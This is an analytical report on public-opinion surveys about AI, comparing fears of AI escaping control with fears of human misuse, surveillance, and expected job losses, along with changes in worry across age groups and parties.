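Resistance to AI seems to depend mostly on who makes the final decision in medicine, and on what human contact would be lost in companionship. The popularity of the conversation partner in elderly care looks like an exception, unless people imagined it talking to someone who would otherwise be alone. The UK question about care robots, by contrast, mentioned patients missing out on contact with human carers. Researchers could test this explanation by randomly splitting a sample in two and describing the same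 companion to one half as a replacement for a carer's daily visit, and to the other as company for the hours when nobody comes.

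## Do people fear AI escaping control, or people using AI to control them?

People fear that AI may escape human control, or that a company, a government or a criminal may use obedient AI against everyone else. Most Americans say they worry about AI acting on its own, but when a pollster made them choose, more were worried about the people using it.

Quinnipiac University published that poll on 30 September 2026, after what it called "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Agents are AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

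| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Could future AI systems threaten human survival? | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Which is the greater concern? | People using AI to harm humanity 52%, autonomous AI agents harming humanity 33%, neither 2%, no opinion 12% |
| How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, not at all 45% |
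| How important are guardrails for AI systems? | Very 74%, somewhat 17%, not so important 3%, not at all 4% |
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| What should US companies do about the pace of development? | Stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems 30%, slow down 47%, another answer or none 23% |

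The first two results are compatible, since one person could easily give both answers. If 73% were concerned about human survival and only 33% were more worried about agents, at least 40% of Americans must have been concerned about survival without choosing agents as the greater worry. The 73% may therefore include people who fear that a government or terrorist group will use AI to make a weapon, as well as people who fear loss of control.

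Respondents had to choose between people and agents, with no "both equally" among the published answers. Someone who fears people only slightly more than agents therefore counts the same as someone who thinks rogue machines are nonsense. But participants in the German survey of 71 scenarios, who didn't have to choose, also rated misuse by criminals as worse and much more likely than AI that humans can no longer control.

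Experience may explain part of the difference. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked in its UK survey about harms from AI-generated content, 61% said they had encountered false information, 58% financial fraud and 58% deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). People can't always tell whether AI played a part in a fraud, so the true figures may be lower. Still, most people believe they have already seen someone misuse AI, while hardly anyone has personally dealt with a system that nobody could stop.

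Some worries could be about either AI escaping control or people misusing it. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reports further results from the October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, in which 73% saw a high risk of AI leading to hacking into secure systems, more than the 65% who feared significant job losses. A criminal could use AI to break into a bank, but an AI agent could also do it without instructions, and the result doesn't show which people had in mind.

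### How deep does the fear of losing control go?

People can tell a pollster they are concerned without any effort, so the 73% is a better guide to how widespread the fear is than to how much it matters to them. About half of this group, or 38% of all adults, were very concerned.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a *Politico* poll of more than 2,000 adults, conducted the same month. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Some 17% were almost certain it could, and 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent.

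"Terrified" is too strong for these answers. A "moderate" chance might mean 5% to one respondent and 50% to another, and people can believe a disaster is possible without feeling much about it. The 17% are the most likely to be frightened, but even they said only that AI *could* destroy humanity.

People's views on policy suggest serious worry, though not panic. In a poll that CBS News reported in September 2026 in *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, although pessimism outweighed optimism overall. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems.

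The *Politico* poll seems to show a stronger reaction, with 48% agreeing that AI is now so advanced that development should pause. The difference is probably due to the answer options. According to Landymore, the alternative to pausing was to continue building powerful AI for its potential benefits. Respondents who would have preferred to slow down could not say so, and many may have chosen the pause. Quinnipiac's 30% is therefore the better estimate of how many people would prefer a complete stop to a slowdown.

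Even support for a slowdown is limited evidence of deep fear, because most respondents would give up little they can see. Slower development might delay a new medicine or a better chatbot, but Quinnipiac didn't mention such losses in its questions about safety standards and the pace of development. The 86% who support standards "even if it slows down AI development" accepted a drawback that falls mainly on the companies, at least as the question presents it.

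#### What people mention without a prompt

People mention loss of control much less when they describe their fears in their own words. In the American study of 40 hopes and fears, participants mentioned job losses and irresponsible use of AI more often than uncontrollable AI. Even if each mention of uncontrollable AI came from a different person, only 15% of participants brought it up.

YouGov used an AI program to interview Americans about AI and sorted the conversations by topic. The second most common topic was the accuracy and bias of information, including fake media. Those conversations were fairly negative on average, with a tone score of 3.5 out of 10. Much of this topic concerns what people do with AI, or errors it makes in ordinary use, rather than AI escaping human control.

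A person can fear AI escaping control without that being their main concern. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told a reporter that his main concern was job loss, including losing his own job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

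People can be sincerely worried about losing control of AI even if they mention it only when prompted. Few people asked about their worries would mention nuclear war, but most would call it a serious danger if a pollster brought it up. The study of 40 hopes and fears appeared in 2025, before the warnings of 2026, so loss of control may come to mind more readily now. Collecting new open-ended answers would be the best way to find out.

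#### Outside the United States

Surveys find this fear in Europe as well as in the United States, although the European questions differ too much to rank countries. In Britain, 36% saw AI as a threat to the survival of humanity in 2016, and in the study published in 2019, 45% were concerned about computers becoming more powerful than people. In late summer 2023, the UK government found widespread recognition of several existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). The words people most often used to describe their feelings about AI included "scary" and "worry", but also "unsure".

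As a rough estimate from the Swedish survey of 2024, two years before the American polls of September 2026, between 33% and 44% of Swedes expected AI to lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. The "optimists" and "ambivalents" who expected this made up about 33% of the population, and the total would be 44% if every member of the small sceptical group had also expected it.

Germans rated it slightly likely that humans would lose control of AI within ten years, but unlikely that AI would destroy humanity. A question about survival, such as Quinnipiac's, may therefore miss people who expect humans to lose control of AI without being wiped out. These European surveys don't cover the Asian countries where people are most excited about AI, so the fear could be much weaker there, or could exist alongside the excitement.

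### Did the news of 2026 create the fear?

Americans had many chances to hear alarming news about AI in September 2026. Besides the warnings about agents, Landymore reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

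The public's unease seems to predate this news, at least about the pace of AI development, because polls from earlier in the year don't show much less of it. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Fox News poll of voters from January, and YouGov (2026) asked a similar question for *The Economist* in May. The latest figures are in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), which reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel. AP-NORC is a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago.

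| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The table shows that most Americans already thought AI was developing too fast several months before September. The fall from 71% to 64% isn't evidence that people became less worried, because YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC doesn't.

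Quinnipiac's polling is a better test because it asked the same question before and after the news. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. The share expecting more good was 34% both times.

That question isn't well suited to detecting a new fear of rogue machines, however, because a person can become much more worried about the end of humanity and still find AI useful for writing emails. Quinnipiac University gives no earlier figure to compare with its 73%, so the news may have raised concern about survival considerably without changing the answers about daily life. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll from 18–21 September, suggests that concern has risen recently on some questions.

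Earlier British evidence also links concern to the news. The UK government thought that recognition of existential risks in 2023 probably reflected how often the subject had come up in the preceding months. In the same survey, data breaches and leaks were the subject people most often remembered from news stories about data, and hacking or theft of badly stored data was the risk they chose most often. News of two large breaches, at the Electoral Commission and the Police Service of Northern Ireland, had appeared during the survey. This is consistent with news directing people's fears, but people who already worry about breaches may also be more likely to notice and remember such stories.

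The news of 2026 may have made loss of control more vivid and perhaps more frightening, but it probably did not create the fear. More than a third of Britons already saw AI as a threat to humanity ten years earlier.

It is also unclear whose warnings people believed. Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying", because only 26% in the *Politico* poll thought the leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. But people who don't dismiss a warning as marketing weren't necessarily persuaded by it. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 24% had even some trust in the leaders of AI companies, far fewer than the two-thirds who saw a moderate chance of disaster in the *Politico* poll. So most people who see a danger probably don't trust the executives warning about it. They may have come to their view independently, or may find a warning more believable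 when it seems to go against the speaker's interests.

### Human control, but by which humans?

About eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. According to Labow, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say this, although 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

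The eight in ten who agreed that human control of AI is important don't necessarily fear that AI will escape it, since hardly anyone would tell a pollster that control of a powerful technology is unimportant. About as many Americans wanted the government to protect workers.

Answers about specific decisions show more clearly what people mean by control. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. For each of these decisions, between 45% and 54% opposed using AI at all. Yet 27% of Americans use AI every day. Americans seem happy to use AI for their own purposes but not to let institutions use it to make decisions about them.

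Decisions made by software involve both the fear of AI escaping control and the fear of people using AI to control others. When software rejects a loan application, a machine has made the decision, but it is following the bank's policy. Putting a human in charge would help only if the applicant trusted that person more than the software.

Many Americans don't trust the people who would be in charge of AI. According to Semafor, 27% trust businesses to use it responsibly. In a CBS News poll, large majorities thought AI companies promote AI to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they trusted neither main political party to handle AI well, and in the October poll about half said the same.

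Distrust extends to the military's use of AI. YouGov (2026) found in March that more Americans supported than opposed limits on how the US military uses AI tools.

These answers help explain why 52% were more worried about people than about agents. They also make it hard to turn the demand for human control into a policy. Someone who fears autonomous machines may be satisfied if an official can switch them off, but someone who fears the official will see the switch as giving that official more power.

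### When does watching protect, and when does it intrude?

Surveillance is the clearest case of people using AI to gain power over others. Yet many people welcome it in some settings, and the same software can have both uses they like and uses they dislike.

#### Police cameras

Police use face recognition to compare faces in camera footage with pictures of people they are looking for. In the UK survey of late 2024, 90% of respondents had heard of this use of AI and 39% were concerned about it. On average, they saw more benefit than cause for concern, which was true of only three of the six uses that the Ada Lovelace Institute had also covered two years earlier.

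Only 39% of respondents were concerned about police face recognition overall, but 54% picked false accusations from a list of possible problems. At least 15% of respondents therefore recognised this risk without being concerned overall. They may think that catching criminals justifies occasional mistakes, or that they won't be the ones falsely accused.

People from groups that may be at greater risk of a mistake were more worried. Among Black and Asian respondents, 57% and 52% respectively were concerned about police face recognition, and 66% and 62% picked false accusations as a concern. They have reason to worry, as research cited by the institute found that face recognition was more accurate for white men than for darker-skinned women. Past experience of the police could also play a part, and people who expect a camera to mistake them for a criminal may see it as a threat rather than protection.

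The British do not accept everything the state does with AI. In the same survey, 59% were concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, up from 44% two years earlier. Both uses give officials information about individuals, but face recognition is meant to protect most people from others, while a welfare assessment can cost a claimant money.

#### Monitoring at work

In spring 2024, the European Commission asked EU citizens about eight workplace uses of digital technologies, including AI. The table lists them from most to least popular.

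| Use at work | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Improving workers' safety and security | 67% positive |
| Allocating tasks or managing shifts | 49% positive, 44% negative |
| Collecting, processing and storing workers' personal data | 49% negative |
| Gathering extra information on job applicants | 50% negative |
| Selecting job applicants | 57% negative |
| Assessing workers' performance | 57% negative |
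| Monitoring workers | 63% negative |
| Firing workers automatically | 78% negative |

At least 30% of respondents must have viewed the technology positively for safety but negatively for monitoring. Yet a safety system may also have to monitor workers. For example, a camera that warns drivers when they are falling asleep also records when they yawn, look away or take a break.

One likely reason for the difference is that a safety system helps the person it watches, while monitoring mainly gives the employer information that could lead to a reprimand or dismissal. The strong dislike of automatic firing fits this explanation. But the threat of punishment can't be the only reason, because people disliked monitoring slightly more than performance assessment, which is more directly tied to pay and discipline. Some people may also dislike being watched all day.

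The wording probably matters as well. "Improving safety" describes a goal few people would oppose without saying how it would be achieved, while "monitoring workers" describes only a method. The gap between the two results therefore overstates how differently people would judge the same camera. To measure the effect of purpose, a researcher would have to describe an identical camera to everyone and change only what the employer does with the recordings.

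People currently in work were more positive than others about the use of these technologies in the workplace. If people disliked these tools mainly because they expected to be monitored, workers should have been more negative. Workers were also generally younger than retired people, and they included managers, who may do the monitoring themselves. Even so, the result suggests that people who are more likely to be watched aren't always more worried, although they seem to be in the case of police cameras.

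Rules may make monitoring at work more acceptable. In the same survey, 82% thought rules to protect workers' privacy were important, 77% wanted workers and their representatives involved in the design and adoption of new technology, and 72% wanted limits on automated monitoring. But only 49% of workers said their employer had told them about its use of digital technologies to manage activities, and 18% said they had received a detailed explanation.

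#### Who holds the data

How safe people think information is can also depend on which organisation holds it. In the UK government's 2023 survey, 75% of respondents trusted the National Health Service to use data to benefit society, compared with 63% for university researchers, 62% for pharmaceutical companies, 41% for both the government and big technology companies, and 28% for social media companies.

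This is stronger evidence than the comparison between safety and monitoring at work, because only the organisation changed from question to question. Drug companies also did much better than the government, so people don't simply trust public bodies and distrust private ones. They may be judging what each organisation is for. A hospital that knows someone's heart rate can use it to treat them, whereas a social media company would be more likely to use it to sell advertising.

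People who trust an organisation can still fear that their data will end up elsewhere. When asked about the greatest risks of data use, 57% of people chose hacking or theft and 55% chose the sale of data for profit. Only 28% of women and 37% of men chose surveillance. In Britain at least, more people worry that their data will be stolen or sold than that whoever collected it will watch them.

Globally, people are almost evenly split over whether companies can be trusted with their data. In Ipsos's 2026 AI Monitor, an average of 47% agreed that they trusted companies to protect their personal data, and 43% disagreed. Some people tend to agree with any statement, so the small lead for trust could disappear if Ipsos asked whether people distrust companies with their data.

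## Why do people expect AI to destroy jobs but seldom their own?

The 2026 AI Monitor from Ipsos shows that, across 32 countries, an average of 40% of people expect AI to make the job market worse in the next few years, but only 15% expect it to make their own job worse. Other surveys show a similar gap in the United States and Britain.

The size of the gap depends heavily on what pollsters ask about people's own jobs. In the AI Monitor, 35% of workers think AI is likely to replace their job within five years, only 5 points below the share of all respondents who expect a worse job market. If the same workers answered both questions about their own job, at least 20% of workers expect AI to replace their job but not to make it worse. Some may plan to retire or find something better. Others may have been thinking of what the job will be like before AI replaces them, and 62% of workers say AI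 has already saved them time. Ipsos (2024) found the same odd combination two years earlier, when 36% expected AI to replace their job and 16% expected their job to get worse.

"Seldom" is therefore too strong for many countries. In Thailand, 64% of workers think AI is likely to replace them, compared with 15% in Sweden. The description fits New Zealand better, where Ipsos (2026) found that 58% of people expect a worse job market but only 23% of workers think AI is likely to replace their job. Differences between the online samples may explain part of the variation between countries.

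### The gap in the United States and Britain

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of US adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The table shows the share expecting fewer jobs in each age group.

| Age | August 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
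| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

Pessimism rose most among adults under 30, who have most of their careers ahead of them. People over 65 are the least pessimistic, but many of them do not have jobs.

Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of American adults expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share of employed Americans concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. The gap between the two shares grew from 35 to 40 points, though personal concern grew faster in proportion. Tamilla Triantoro, a business scholar quoted by TechSpot, says people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out.

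These two questions are not fully comparable, because all adults answered the first and only employed people the second, and because one measured expectation and the other concern. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) avoids both problems. In April 2026, it asked 1,215 British workers how worried they were about various effects of AI, with the same answer options each time. Of these workers, 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses, and 38% were worried about AI replacing their own job. So at least 31% were worried about the economic impact but not about their own job.

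The workers were part of a survey of 2,000 UK residents aged 16 and over. Of the full sample, 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment, while 17% thought it would create at least as many as it eliminates. On a separate question, 22% expected AI to eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest, 31% expected it to eliminate jobs too slowly to cause unrest, 16% expected society to adapt without major disruption, and 31% didn't know.

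People's views on policy are closer to their fears for the country than to their fears for themselves. Among the public, 53% wanted the government to guarantee retraining and support for workers whose jobs AI displaces, while 27% thought keeping skills up to date should mainly be up to individuals. The same share, 53%, supported paying for retraining with a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, and 21% opposed it. Among workers, 53% supported the retraining guarantee, but only 29% thought they were likely to have to retrain for another career because of AI. At least 24% of workers therefore support a guarantee that they don't expect to need.

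### Latin America and the change of question

In Latin American surveys, people's answers about AI and jobs can depend a lot on whose job the question is about. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Will AI Take My Job?*, analysed the answers of 48,403 people in 16 countries to the Latinobarómetro, a regular survey of the region. The table shows the question asked each year and roughly how many people agreed.

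| Year | Statement about AI or robots | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | They will eliminate more jobs than they create | 76% |
| 2018 | They will take my job or a family member's | 84% |
| 2020 | They will take my job within ten years | 45% |
| 2023 | They will take my job within ten years | 47% |

Cremaschi and colleagues treat the four statements as equivalent and describe a fear that peaked in 2018, fell by 2020 and then rose slightly. They acknowledge that mentioning family members probably raised the 2018 figure. But the wording changed more between 2017, when the statement was about jobs in general, and 2020, when it was about the respondent's own job. Agreement fell by about 30 points between those years. British workers show a similar gap between what they expect for other people's jobs and for their own, so the change in wording may explain much of the apparent decline in fear.

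The high figure for 2018 isn't surprising if people counted several jobs. Suppose a family has three workers, and 45% of people in such families expect any given one of those jobs to be lost. If their expectations about the three jobs are unrelated, about 83% (1 − 0.55³) would expect at least one loss. Real expectations within a family are surely related, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. The 2018 data also look odd because nobody in any of the 16 countries strongly disagreed. The answer options or the way researchers recorded them may have differed that year.

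Cremaschi and colleagues name education and political ideology as the most consistent predictors of fear, but the direction of both effects is unclear. They conclude that less educated people are more afraid, yet they report mostly negative coefficients for this group, which in their model would mean less fear. They describe centrists as slightly more fearful in one part of the paper and people on the left as more fearful in another.

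The effects are also small. Mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one answer helps to predict another, was at least six times higher for country than for education in every year. Residents of large cities, especially in 2023, and younger people in some countries tended to be more afraid. General pessimism made surprisingly little difference. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by their background, economic outlook and trust in institutions, and in 2023 between 45% and 49% of each group feared for their own jobs.

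### Is the gap a mistake?

People can expect AI to destroy jobs and correctly expect to keep their own. If AI eliminates 15% of American jobs over 20 years, the 71% who predict fewer jobs will be right, and the 85% of workers whose jobs survive could also be right to expect to keep them. These views are inconsistent only if workers, on average, estimate the risk to their own job as lower than the share of all jobs they expect AI to eliminate. Neither Pew Research Center nor Quinnipiac University asks for these two estimates.

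Employers can also reduce jobs by hiring fewer people, without dismissing anyone. King's College London cites research showing that British companies whose work AI can more easily perform have hired less since 2022, mainly for junior positions. An experienced employee can therefore expect fewer jobs for newcomers and still feel that their own job is safe.

Questions asked only of employed people also leave out anyone who has already lost a job to AI. In Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), a poll of 1,533 Americans from a probability-based panel, unemployed workers were more likely than others to feel AI is already harming their line of work.

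Workers who aren't worried about AI may still feel insecure about their jobs. In a global survey by the payroll company ADP, only 28% of American workers and 5% of Japanese workers felt that their jobs were secure (Fortune, 2026). Workers may worry more about a weak economy or a bad manager than about AI.

### Four possible causes

#### Optimism about oneself

People may think that bad things happen to others. The best evidence comes from another question in the British survey, which divided the sample at random. It asked one half how AI tools were affecting "people's" ability to think for themselves, and 60% said they were making it worse. It asked the other half about their own ability, and 27% said worse. Excluding those in the second half who didn't use AI would raise that figure only to about 33%. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) presents this result and the one on jobs as two cases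 of people thinking that AI affects others but not them.

Employers show a similar pattern. In the same research, King's College London surveyed 506 senior decision-makers in British businesses, and 59% thought AI was likely to eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Only 8% expected AI to replace more than half of the entry-level roles in their own organisation within three years. The questions cover different periods and somewhat different jobs, but employers would be the ones eliminating the jobs, so the prediction can't come true if most of them are exceptions.

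This optimism doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the gap runs in opposite directions in different countries. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. British and American workers thought AI was a bigger threat to society than to their own work, while Danes and Indians thought it was a bigger threat to their own work. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, an AI company that supported the survey.

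The reversal calls for some caution because Jacobs measured the personal threat partly by asking whether AI would significantly change people's jobs, which they may not mind, while the threat to society included politics as well as employment. The Indian respondents also came from an online sample, and 77% had a degree. Still, the same questions gave opposite results in Britain and Denmark, so a universal tendency to think oneself safe can't be the only cause.

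#### Knowledge of one's own work

Teachers know that their job includes handling a child who won't sit still and phoning parents, while an outsider may see only lessons and marking, which look easier to automate. If this inside knowledge explained the gap, people would rate their own occupation as harder to automate than experts do, but would not do the same for other occupations.

*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) asked tax advisers what share of the tasks in four occupations could be automated, and compared their answers with a German expert estimate. For their own occupation, 97.7% gave a lower figure than the experts, but so did 99.3% for tax clerks, 93.9% for certified tax assistants and 89.1% for auditors. They were therefore about as sceptical about automation in related occupations as in their own.

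The advisers did rank the four occupations much as the experts did, so they seem to know which work is more routine. They may also know practical obstacles that the experts missed. All four occupations are familiar to them, so the study doesn't show whether they would be equally sceptical about the work of a journalist or a truck driver.

Knowing a job well isn't always reassuring. Indians who used AI at work were more likely than other Indians to think it would automate their own job, but they saw less of a threat to society from AI. They may have learned how much of their work the tools can do.

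#### News about the national picture

Most people can't observe the national job market directly, so they hear about it from the news, which reports mass layoffs more readily than a week when nobody lost their job. Among British employers using AI, 22% said they had cut roles or reduced hiring because of it. Most workers have probably not seen this happen where they work, yet 32% of the public think AI's main effect on jobs so far has been to replace workers.

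The public is also more willing to believe bad forecasts than good ones. Some 56% thought AI was likely to eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted in 2025. Only 25% believed another widely reported forecast, that AI will create nearly twice as many jobs worldwide as the 90 million it displaces. People may have heard more about the first forecast, or it may have matched what they already thought.

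The national mood could explain Jacobs' reversal. Danes were the least afraid of losing their own jobs to AI, but they were so positive about its effect on the economy that they saw even less risk to society. In Britain, where people are generally gloomy about the economy, they saw more risk to society than to their own jobs. But Danes also have generous support if they lose a job, so their optimism may reflect actual conditions rather than news coverage. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show randomly chosen workers different news reports and see whether their national expectations change more than their personal ones.

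#### Real differences in exposure

An occupation is exposed to AI if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. If people judge their own exposure sensibly, those in exposed occupations should be more worried. Jacobs found that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. This difference matches research on which tasks AI can do. In Britain, 45% of graduate workers were worried about AI replacing them, compared with 34% of non-graduates. Graduates were also more likely to say that AI can already do at least some of their work as well as they can (49% against 33%).

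Exposure helps explain who worries about their own job, but it doesn't account for most of the gap between that worry and worry about the economy. In Britain, worry about the economic impact of job losses is about the same at every level of education. If the workers' average of 69% applied to both groups, the gap would still be about 24 points among graduates, who are more exposed, compared with 35 among non-graduates.

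People also don't seem to reach their forecast of national job losses by adding up the jobs exposed to AI. The typical British guess was that 35% of workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, half the International Monetary Fund's estimate of 70%. People who underestimate how many jobs AI could affect but expect mass unemployment must be assuming that AI will eliminate a large share of the jobs it does affect.

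The evidence is strongest that exposure explains differences between workers. Optimism about oneself probably widens the gap between what people expect for jobs in general and for their own in Britain, where a survey that randomly split its sample found such optimism on another subject. The news plausibly plays a role too, but this is almost untested.

### Relief from drudgery or loss of a livelihood

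The same software can spare one person a dull task and put another out of work. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments that speakers make about AI and finds that they disagree about whether it removes tasks or replaces workers. Optimists argue that machines will take over dangerous or tedious work and free people to do something better, with few jobs lost. That argument fails if employers use the saved time to employ fewer people.

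That helps explain why many people welcome a machine that does their chores but fear one that makes them obsolete, as Britons did in the 2019 study of eight hopes and fears. It also helps explain why 66% of EU citizens agree that robots and AI steal jobs.

Whether people expect relief from AI depends partly on what would be left of their job. When King's College London asked workers what they could do more of if AI took over the routine parts of their work, 22% chose learning new skills, 21% more flexible or shorter hours, and 20% more meaningful work. But 26% expected none of the listed benefits, and the share was higher among non-graduates (35%) than graduates (17%). A warehouse worker whose whole shift is routine may have no more interesting tasks to move on to.

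Graduates therefore have more to hope for from AI, as well as more to fear. In Britain, 41% of graduate workers were excited about AI making their job easier or more interesting, compared with 28% of non-graduates. In the American poll, nearly half of workers with a college degree thought AI would help them with their work and improve their job, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less. Exposure to AI seems to raise both hopes and fears, because a tool that can do much of a person's work can also help them do it.

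Most of the British public (65%) also expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, while only 6% expected them to go mainly to workers who become more productive. When asked how companies would use their savings from AI, 59% thought they would spend them on more AI, leading to further job losses, and 15% thought they would hire people in new roles. Employers were twice as likely as workers to be excited about AI making jobs easier or more interesting (71% against 35%). Half of employers said that making staff redundant because of AI would be a straightforward business decision or a positive step.

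Jacobs' survey shows what happens when people don't have to worry about money. In a simplified version of his model, the guaranteed income *T* that would just persuade someone to give up work is

*T* = *M* + (*W* − *O*) / *a*

where *M* is the person's pay, *W* is what they get from work besides money (such as purpose, company or status), *O* is what they would get from life without the job, and *a* is how much they value extra money. If *W* is smaller than *O*, the person would accept less than their full pay to stop working, and losing the job with that income would be a relief. If *W* is larger, even full pay wouldn't make up for the loss.

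Jacobs asked workers whether they would leave their job for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%. A slight majority would accept 80% or less, and about three-quarters would accept their full salary or less. Jacobs stresses how much people value work for reasons other than pay, and three-quarters of the workers he classified put purpose, community or status first. By his formula, though, most workers would still be better off without their job if the income were safe. The offer was hypothetical, and starting low may have encouraged people to accept less than they wanted.

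For most workers, the fear of automation seems to be largely a fear of losing income. For the 20% who refused to leave their jobs even for 120% of their salary, income isn't the only concern. Refusal was about equally common among people with low, middle and high incomes (21%, 18% and 22%), so well-paid professionals aren't the only ones who would miss their work.

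## Who within a country leans towards hope or fear, and how has this changed?

Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points. It has hardly changed since, but young adults have become much more worried, people aged 50 to 64 have become less worried, and Democrats have overtaken Republicans as the more worried party.

The table shows every result so far for the question Pew Research Center asks its American panel.

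| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The wording changed after 2021, but the jump came later, so the new wording can't explain it. As concern rose, the "equally both" group shrank by 10 points and the excited group by 5. Some excited people may have moved into the "equally both" group while a larger number left it, so we can't infer that two-thirds of the newly concerned came from that group.

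ChatGPT is a plausible cause, as it is for the rise in nervousness that Ipsos found in other countries, since it was released about two weeks before the December 2022 survey. The news coverage that followed probably mattered more than direct experience, because only 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, according to Gottfried and colleagues.

### The young caught up

In 2021, adults under 30 were the least worried age group. The next table shows Pew Research Center's figures for the share of each group who were more concerned than excited.

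| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nationally, concern stood at 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The 4-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups in 2026 could be due to chance, but changes of 12 or 13 points are much harder to explain that way.

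Many young adults must have changed their minds between 2023 and 2026, because people who turned 18 in that time can't account for the rise in concern. They made up about a quarter of adults under 30 in 2026. If the other three-quarters had stayed at 42%, about 94% of the newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited to bring the group to 55%.

Which age group looks most fearful depends on the question. In the February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. Respondents could also say they weren't sure, and 21% of the oldest group did, compared with 8% of the youngest. Some older people who call themselves concerned may be uneasy about AI without firmly expecting harm.

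Young Americans have become more likely to expect job losses from AI, but their pessimism extends beyond jobs. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that young adults have grown more pessimistic since 2022 about whether AI in medicine would improve patients' health. In a Gallup survey cited in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI.

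Internationally, young people are slightly more excited and slightly more nervous about AI than the public as a whole. In the 2026 Ipsos AI Monitor, 56% of people under 35 were excited and 52% were nervous, so at least 8% were both. These were the highest figures for any age group, compared with averages of 51% and 50% for all ages. In the United States, young people are nearly as likely as people over 65 to be mainly concerned, but more likely to be mainly excited (11% against 4%).

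### The parties changed places

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2023, 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, compared with 46% of Democrats. By June 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Each group includes independents who lean towards that party.

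Democrats were more negative about AI than Republicans in 2026. In the February survey, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on society. In September, YouGov found a much larger gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show how much the gap changed between February and September.

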